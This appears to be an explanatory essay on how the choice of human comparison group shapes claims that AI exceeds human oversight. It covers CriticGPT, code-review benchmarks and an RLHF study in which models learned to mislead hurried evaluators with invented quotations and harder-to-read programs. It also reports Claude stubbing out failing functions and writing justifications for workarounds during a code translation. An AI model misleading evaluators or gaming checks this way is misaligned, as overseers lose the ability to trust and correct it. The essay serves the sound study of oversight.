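# How the choice of human comparison group shapes claims that AI exceeds human oversight

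## What a human baseline is, and what it can show about oversight

Human oversight of AI means people checking an AI system's outputs or actions well enough to catch and correct problems. It is the usual response to concerns that automated systems make mistakes or cause harm. Rules for high-risk AI often require a person to keep control and make the final decision. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), policymakers and companies hope this will lead to fewer harmful operations, attention to ethical priorities and compliance with the law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes among overseers people trained to take over from an AI system, experts who evaluate individual outputs and specialists in technical failures.

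Mitchell and colleagues point out that putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the person will notice anything. Researchers therefore try to measure how well people do, often by comparing them with AI. A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular group of people, under stated conditions, against which researchers compare an AI system. Whether a higher AI score shows that people can no longer oversee the system depends on who was in the comparison group and what they had to work with.

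### Human judgement in training

People also judge AI systems while developers are still building them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the steps. Human annotators rank a language model's outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several annotators judged the same output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

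The annotators are overseers, and the model can learn their blind spots. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), annotators who know less than the model may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, or reward a wrong one because it looks convincing.

That difficulty is called scalable oversight, a term that now also covers methods for helping people correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions that show how the meaning has shifted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a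 task requires. The problem thus changed from a shortage of human time to a shortage of human ability, and an experiment that gives people a few minutes per answer can easily make the first look like the second.

### One AI score, six human ones

A small study of pronouns shows how much room there is in the phrase "human performance". Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to read Reddit comments and decide what "they" referred to: several people, one specific person, or nobody in particular (as in "every driver should lock their car"). The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The human figure could be any of these:

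| Human baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed skills in English language | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who claimed none | 69.0% |
| Best-scoring half of the attentive language-skilled participants | 78.5% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of all 48 language-skilled participants | 86.2% |
| Best single person | 95.7% |

Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific, usually without relevant training. The model leads them by about 26 points, leads the majority vote by 8, and trails the best annotator by one. Some of these figures are uncertain. There were only seven students, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. The best annotator labelled just 48 comments, and the highest of 73 scores will owe something to luck. However, Hartmann rescored the models on the comments this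 annotator had labelled, and the best model reached 89.9%.

### The choices that make a baseline

Anyone who builds a human baseline has to decide at least eight things: whom to recruit, how to select among the recruits, how much time to give them, which tools to allow, how much to pay them, how to prepare them, whether to pool their answers, and whether to let an AI help them.

The choice of whom to recruit can by itself change a result several-fold. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR had outside contractors attempt software issues that the code's maintainers had also resolved. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, probably because they did not know the code. An AI system may therefore be faster than the contractors but slower than the maintainers.

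No single comparison group suits every purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to place AI systems on the whole range of human ability. A bank that wants to know whether its own auditors can catch a model's errors would learn little from such a sample.

Researchers may give recruits an entrance test, exclude inattentive ones or count only the best attempts. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. AI systems had outscored people on most of them. For one test, researchers had accepted only workers who got at least 65% of the practice items right. For six others, they had accepted only those who did at least as well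 as the median worker in training. On one of those six, people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number given to the AI systems.

The effect of time is easiest to see in QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Several experiments on oversight use it because an experimenter can make the questions hard for a human judge by cutting the reading time or withholding the story, and can still check the judge's answers against the correct ones. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that readers could not answer by skimming, so they gave five people 45 seconds for each question and gave others unlimited time. On half of the questions in the final dataset, most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer. When three new readers with no time limit voted on a sample of the questions, they got 93.5% right.

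Bowman and colleagues later gave four people five minutes per question. Individually they averaged 48.6%, and their combined answers reached 50.0%. The best AI configuration scored 66.9%, which was 17 points above the group's combined score but 27 below that of the unhurried readers. The unhurried readers also had a different incentive, a bonus for accuracy, but the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so people could do little in five.

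There is less evidence on the effect of pay. Hourly rates for the SuperGLUE tests ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay partly explains the machines' large lead on the lowest-paying test. They may be right, but the tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay.

Preparation ranges from a page of instructions to days of study. Hartmann gave participants a 250-word explanation and ten examples. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experiments, used 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task and paid each to read up on it for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. They worked with the same AI coding model as the systems under test, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The result is a demanding baseline for unaided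 research judgement, but it does not show how well the same experts would do if they could argue with an AI.

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions and the same access to tools. This makes the comparison fair, but a reviewer at work need not be limited to the AI's tools and may have a search engine, testing software and a colleague to consult.

### What a majority vote does to the verdict

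Pooling reviewers' judgments can reverse a result without anyone getting better at the task. Suppose that single reviewers are right 70% of the time and an AI 75%. Now let three reviewers independently answer yes or no, with the majority answer final. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 cubed, or 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441, where the 3 stands for the three people who might be the one in error. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than the AI. With five such reviewers, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time.

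The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785: if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other still make the same mistakes when they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. In a simple model, the three reviewers all give the same answer in some share of cases, where the vote is only as accurate as a single reviewer, and judge independently in the rest. Once the shared cases exceed about 40%, the vote's accuracy falls below the AI's 75%, and the AI again comes out ahead.

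Voting can even lower accuracy. On questions where the evidence misleads people, so that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time. This matters especially for oversight, because all the reviewers of an AI's answer read the same text, and if it is wrong but well written, it may mislead them all.

Combining real people's answers by vote raised accuracy much more on one test than on another. Bowman and colleagues also used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Four people averaged 57.2%, while their vote, which gave more weight to confident answers, scored 66.0%. This roughly matched the best AI configuration's 65.6%, a figure that came from picking the best of 20 attempts at reasoning. On the five-minute QuALITY questions, the same kind of vote added just over a percentage point, probably because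 too few readers had found the relevant passage for a vote to help much.

### Three kinds of experiment

Reports that AI beats people at checking or arguing come from experiments of three kinds, and only one of them tests oversight directly.

In a substitution experiment, the AI does the overseer's job, and researchers score it against people who do the same job. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, is partly of this kind. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used such an experiment to check its AI judge, OpenAI's o3 model, which graded the responses of AI assistants. On 900 of the responses, which 468 Prolific workers also graded, the model agreed with the average human grade more closely (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.320). Where the model and workers differed, the researchers tended to side with the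 model and suggested the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. A result like this is a reason to give some of the checking to an AI, but it doesn't show whether people could catch o3's own mistakes.

In an oversight experiment, people judge the AI's own output. The researchers have the ground truth, meaning the answers they treat as correct, so they can measure the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept as right. Accuracy is a poor substitute because if an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a reviewer who approves everything will be 90% accurate but catch none of the 10 errors. A high false approval rate is direct evidence that oversight failed for those people, with the time and tools they had.

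In a persuasion experiment, an AI and a group of human persuaders try to change the same people's minds. The persuaders are the human baseline, and they have ranged from crowdworkers to champion debaters. The people they try to persuade are a separate group with their own knowledge and motives. They usually listen and report an opinion, and a change of opinion is not necessarily an error, since they may have moved towards the truth. These experiments therefore bear only indirectly on oversight. An overseer who gives in to a fluent argument is a weak check on an AI, but an experiment can show this weakness only if it includes false claims and some reason to resist them.

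### Three claims, and the baseline each one needs

The most modest claim is that AI beats the overseers now employed. To support it, a study must test those overseers, or people much like them, at their usual pace and pay and with their usual tools. Crowdworkers can be the right baseline if they do the job in practice, but Hartmann wanted to know about student assistants and judged the crowdworkers unlikely to be a suitable control group. Even when the claim holds, the remedy may simply be to hire other people or give overseers more time.

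The claim that AI beats any unaided person is much larger, and one person who reliably does better is enough to refute it. Testing it requires the best people available, with time, preparation and a reason to try, and requires their top scores as well as their average. IBM's Watson met that standard when it played the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers have often relied on a vague estimate of human performance. The claim can also be true of every individual but false of a committee, as the reviewers at 70% show, so researchers should specify which they mean.

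The strongest claim is that no assisted team can check the AI. The baseline for this claim has to be people working together with good tools, AI help and enough time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a lone AI against a lone person answers a different question from testing the two as a team, and this claim is about teams. One team's failure cannot establish it, and it becomes more plausible only as different teams, using different methods, fail at the same task.

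Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers therefore can't assume complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Crowdworkers gained less from AI help than other participants did, so a study that tests AI help on crowdworkers may underestimate its benefit.

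These averages cover many kinds of tasks and vary widely between experiments. They also don't measure oversight, since an overseer can do worse than the AI at a task and still notice when the AI has gone wrong. The evidence on teams built to notice such errors comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable-oversight methods in production.

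## Bugs in code: OpenAI's CriticGPT against paid reviewers

OpenAI ran one such experiment with the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to help these contractors catch more bugs. It reads a programming question and an answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the code. The researchers compared its reviews with those the contractors wrote alone and with its help. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment tested OpenAI's actual overseers, which few laboratory studies can do.

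### Planted bugs and blind ratings

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, the edited code made one list with several names instead of several separate lists, so a change made under one name appeared under all of them.

The contractors who planted the bugs also had access to an AI critic, and the researchers asked them for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the AI and the research team. If anything, this screening favoured the human reviewers. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs planted in the same way, but ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

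Another set of test items contained errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. An earlier rater had given each of these answers a low score and described a clear fault. Such errors are closer to what overseers meet at work, but they were less severe on average. They were also easier for people to spot, because the set included only errors that a rater had already caught.

Contractors from the same pool scored the reviews. Each rater saw four reviews of the same code side by side, did not know who or what had written them, and never rated their own. They scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers kept these questions separate because a review can describe a serious bug correctly and also make a false claim, or make no mistakes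 but find only trivia.

CriticGPT learned from ratings of this kind through RLHF, with a reward model that predicted how highly contractors would rate a review. The researchers then added a search that repeatedly forced the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, producing 28 candidate reviews. The search picked the review with the highest total of predicted score plus a bonus for each quoted passage, so a bigger bonus gave longer reviews. At the standard setting, CriticGPT commented on four passages on average.

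### Fifty minutes per answer

The baseline reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item, ten times as long as Bowman and colleagues allowed their readers. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline items, though they declined only 4% of them.

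On the planted bugs, raters preferred the AI's review to the contractor's more than 80% of the time. On the naturally occurring errors they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. (OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement, also gives a figure of 63%, but that one compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT.)

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why the contractors had done worse, and they list three causes in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were hard to spot. A manager could address the shortage of comments by changing the instructions, and the missing knowledge by matching reviewers to code they know. Only the least important cause, the difficulty of the bugs, suggests a limit on what people can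 see.

### Why longer reviews catch more bugs

A reviewer who makes more comments is more likely to catch any given bug. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the planted bug and a 20% chance of describing a problem that does not exist, independently of the other comments. A review with two comments then catches the bug 51% of the time and contains at least one invented problem 36% of the time. With four comments, the figures are 76% and 59%. A score that counts only caught bugs rises by 25 points, even though the reviewer is no better at reading code.

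Recall is the share of real bugs that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right. McAleese and colleagues found a trade-off between the two throughout the project. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The contractors caught fewer bugs, but their reviews contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than either model's.

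Part of CriticGPT's lead in caught bugs comes from writing more comments than the contractors did, but it is hard to know how much. A fairer test would have asked the contractors for as many comments as CriticGPT made, or compared the two at the same rate of invented bugs. The overall preference ratings partly address this, since the researchers told raters to favour accurate and concise reviews, and the raters still preferred CriticGPT's. But the raters came from the same pool as the contractors who wrote the competing reviews. A rater may have known a library no better than the contractor who missed the bug, and so failed to recognise a false claim about it. McAleese and colleagues also worried that contractors would struggle to check obscure claims.

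### The critic and the contractor together

In the assisted condition, contractors received a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than the reviews contractors wrote unaided. Raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones 60% of the time.

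The person thus mainly filtered out the AI's false alarms. This is a modest form of complementarity, since the team found no more bugs than the AI did alone. False alarms matter to a company that uses the reviews to train a model, because each one may teach the model to avoid something harmless.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT without the added search on a large number of answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". The answers came from ChatGPT's training data, most of which was not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside its comments. In 24% of these cases, they judged that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

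The apparent fourfold gain from AI help compares two percentages that seem to have different denominators. The 24% refers to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported problems in half of the answers, and the rest were sound, 24% of the reported ones would be 12% of the total. If it had reported problems in a quarter, the gain would vanish. There was also no independent ground truth, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. Still, a critic that directs people to the right quarter of the data is useful. The 6% also suggests that a second unaided reader from the same pool would have found little that the first had missed, which is a reason to expect little from pooling contractors.

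### From paid contractors to "typical humans"

Under the chart of caught bugs, McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They describe their contractors as a representative sample of the experienced contractors used in production. They conclude that language models have passed the point at which "typical humans can consistently evaluate their output without help".

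The two statements do not contradict each other, since typical people may fail where some people succeed. A typical person, who cannot program, would surely have done worse on this test than the contractors. But the experiment measured how often a written review mentioned a particular bug, which is not what the conclusion is about. A contractor who overlooked the planted bug but rejected the code because of another serious one would have scored a miss. The study does not report how often reviewers approved faulty code. For the broad claim, McAleese and colleagues instead cite the models' strong results on PhD-level science questions, which involve answering questions rather than checking answers.

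An experiment in the appendix comes closer to measuring evaluation itself. Contractors from the same pool saw two solutions to a competition problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. To find problems where the contractors struggled to choose, the researchers had to sample ChatGPT's answers many times, because the model rarely solved problems that hard. So in 2024, much of the code that these reviewers misjudged was also close to the hardest the model could write. Models can now solve much harder problems. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help the contractors choose, so the evidence that AI helps reviewers is weaker where the researchers scored the final choice.

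The study supports the modest claim that AI beat the human overseers employed at the time, who were doing their usual work and had plenty of time. It doesn't show how specialists in the relevant libraries would have done.

### Later AI reviewers, and the people beside them

By 2026, AI reviewers could search a whole code base and run programs, and the usual human comparison had become a project's own developers, who know the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI can both write and review software with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program that others review before accepting) from established open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9%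 of cases, while people alone had caught 50%.

The human score of 50% follows from the study's design, as Yang and colleagues note. They selected 500 bugs that the project's reviewers had caught before accepting the change and 500 that the reviewers had missed. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones. With 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, the human score would have been 80% and the AI's 76.5%. The researchers did find similar numbers of both kinds, but only after filtering out most of the candidates.

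The 64.2% is the more informative result, because it means the AI would have caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people who knew the project missed. Adding those to the bugs people caught gives a combined rate of 82.1%, provided that people review as carefully with an AI as they did without one.

This benchmark, CRBugBench, measures only recall, and its results again show the effect of longer reviews. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, models five months apart, the share of bugs found in the first five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9%, while the average review grew from about two comments to about six. When only the first comment is counted, the share rose from 36% to 42%. The extra bugs are real, but nobody counted how many of the extra comments were false.

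The AI reviewers also did much worse on two large private code bases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. In one open-source case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the condition's intended behavior. Human reviewers were better than the AI reviewers at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs.

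AI help may also do less for experts than it did for OpenAI's contractors. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers' attention shifted, and they found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They also saved no time.

AI reviewers can look almost useless when scored against a different answer key. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language how to behave in a project. They gathered 1,962 objections that human reviewers had raised to changes in such files, checked that the objections were sound, and gave the same changes to three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the objections.

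Human reviewers score 100% on this test by definition, and an AI gets no credit for finding a serious fault that no person mentioned. The reviewers who set the standard were also unusually attentive, since 71.9% of the 2,870 changes in the wider sample had no substantive review. But using human reviews as the answer key cannot explain the whole gap. Half of CRBugBench also consists of problems that human reviewers had raised, and Opus 5 did well there. Those problems were confirmed bugs in code, whereas the objections to instruction files were often that a rule was unnecessary, out of date or untrue. For example, one file required agents to use a version of a programming language that did not yet exist.

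Like the contractors, AI reviewers can miss bugs that take knowledge from outside the code to recognize. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude caught all five textbook bugs planted in short functions. Other functions broke the conventions of a trade, for example by dividing an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days. Four models' detection rates on these ranged from 0% to 100%. The test had no human group, but someone who works in insurance would be the natural comparison.

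### False alarms at work

OpenAI's later code reviewer deliberately gives up some recall because the team wanted each comment to be worth reading; developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice"; Trębacz had worked on both systems. The team expresses a comment's value as the chance that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm.

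Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, a review comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A reviewer whose comments are right half the time then saves an average of 15 minutes per comment, while one whose comments are right a tenth of the time wastes an average of 13, even if it catches every bug in the program.

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, but they had no human reviewers for comparison. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that developers on software projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Adoption is a rough measure of quality, since a developer may ignore a correct suggestion from a bot or accept a colleague's out of courtesy. Still, the gap is large and favors the human reviewers, whereas the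 count of caught bugs favored the AI.

According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, said that the project had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools. He added that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". OpenAI's contractors did much the same job with CriticGPT's comments.

AI-written code may also take more reviewing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. At OpenAI, 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the company's Codex system led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. Neither result measures how many bugs the reviewers missed.

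Human reviewers sometimes do worse than AI because they never look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have done so. A referee with a few unpaid hours may reasonably skip the code, so skipping it is little evidence of whether they could have found a bug there.

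### A million lines and one engineer

The 2024 contractors had 50 minutes to review a short piece of code. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the original's length as 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The final change added about a million lines. If a contractor's snippet ran to 50 lines, one person working at the contractors' pace would need about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, to read the added lines.

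Sumner therefore read only part of the code and supervised the process that produced it. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, two others were told to find reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448, watched the output, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust. At one point Claude began replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

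The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million individual checks and runs on either version of the program. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version once they all passed. Since then, users and developers have found 19 regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. One occurred because a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked in debug builds but failed for users.

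Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. But Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

No human team translated Bun for comparison, so nobody knows how many regressions a year of ordinary work would have produced. The 19 regressions are only those found so far, which isn't enough to calculate a false approval rate. But the case shows one engineer overseeing far more code than a person could read, using AI reviewers, an older version to compare against and a very large set of tests. A team writing new software would have no older version and would have to write the tests first.

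## Evaluators with only minutes: when training on human approval misleads the judge

OpenAI's contractors took about 50 minutes over each review. Many people who rate AI answers get only a few minutes, and RLHF may train a model to give wrong answers that they don't have time to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by showing time-limited evaluators answers from the same models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the models were right about as often as before, but the evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers.

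### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The researchers used two small models, one for each task. For the reading task, they took passages from QuALITY and cut the four answer options to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The evaluator saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

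The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Evaluators could run the program on their own test cases, but the interface blocked copying to keep them from asking ChatGPT. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the APPS tests for that problem, an average of 34.

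For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people who knew Python, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Everyone judged ten practice items, and the researchers dropped anyone who was careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The remaining 35 readers and 10 programmers were more carefully chosen than most crowdworkers. Each group judged the answers that both versions of a model gave to 250 questions. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version had answered.

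The model learned from substitutes for these evaluators' verdicts. In the reading task, one reward model had learned from people's earlier verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, no large set of human verdicts existed, so the researchers watched evaluators work in a pilot. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This crude rule matched an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as a second evaluator's verdicts did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

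### More approval without more accuracy

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each column. In the two reading settings, 71% and 76% of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, as did nine of the ten programmers, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on so few people (p = 0.049).

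With an error rate of 58.5%, the readers did worse than a coin toss. A majority vote would not have helped, because if three independent readers each approve a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, the majority approves it 72% of the time. For programs, a vote of three would have cut the false approval rate from 29.6% to 21.1% before RLHF, but only from 47.9% to 46.9% after it. These calculations assume that all wrong answers were equally convincing, which they surely were not, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

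The evaluators' written comments suggest why they were fooled. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one example about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

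The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the tests in the collection.

### How much of the result comes from the clock

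The evaluators, time limits, tools and pay were the same for both versions of a model, so the rise in false approvals must come from the change in the answers. That change doesn't explain why readers already approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers before any RLHF, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and when Pang and colleagues let readers take their time, the readers' vote was nearly always right.

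Wen and colleagues measured the time people spent and ruled out the possibility that they had tried less hard on the answers the model gave after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. But people were working close to the time limit, and some might have caught the error with another five minutes.

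The 24-point rise may depend on the time limit. Invented quotations are most likely to fool readers who have no time to look for them in the text, and software that searched the passage for each quotation would expose them immediately. The experiment had no group with more time or better tools, so it cannot show how much of the rise would remain with either.

Extra time alone might help less with the programs, because the evaluators' tests were too easy. Competitive programmers often write a second solution that is slow but plainly correct, then compare the two programs on hundreds of random inputs. That would probably catch many of these errors, but it is hard to do in ten minutes. The researchers also tried a more advanced tool called a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but it did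 little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model.

Low pay is unlikely to explain the evaluators' errors. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes each. But the programmers' bonuses cast doubt on a secondary finding, that RLHF made people more confident in their mistakes. Programmers who claimed full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Someone who is right with probability *p* expects 1 + 8*p* dollars from claiming certainty and 2 + 2*p* from claiming 75%, so claiming certainty pays better whenever *p* is above one in six. Wen and colleagues also advise caution about the confidence figures.

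They also trained versions of the models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. These models were right more often, and their false approval rate rose much less. The time limit was the same, so it alone cannot explain the larger rise in the main experiment. In the reading task, though, part of the improvement came from weak arguments that left people unsure, which the researchers counted as a rejection.

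The study did not vary the evaluators' skill, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The most serious criticism concerns how the model learned to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could not check the arguments they scored. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, cut to 482 tokens. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that in 86% to 88% of cases this beginning contained too little information to settle the question, so the model could only guess an answer and argue well for it.

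The reading model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when it was retrained with the general reward, a newer base model (Llama 3.1), the full passages and an instruction to reason before answering. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When the passages were cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The misleading pattern therefore depended on details of the setup beyond the missing text.

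Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the cuts as deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This defence is hard to accept in full, since their paper did not mention the cuts and described its training as standard practice. The reward models also had no text to search, whereas a person with three minutes can look up at least one quotation.

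The critique does not overturn the finding that thirty-five people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation with their retrained model. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short too. They still think it plausible that RLHF can teach models to mislead people, but expect the true effect to be much smaller than the one reported.

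*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect in what models write. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These ratings do not measure how often evaluators approved false statements, because an evaluator can be satisfied without having accepted one.

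The reading model was also no more capable than its judges. It was guessing between two answers, and an ordinary reader with half an hour would have answered more accurately. The study is evidence that a weak model can fool people who lack the time to check it. That should worry anyone who relies on quick ratings, but we can learn little from the study about whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

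### Are hurried raters the right baseline?

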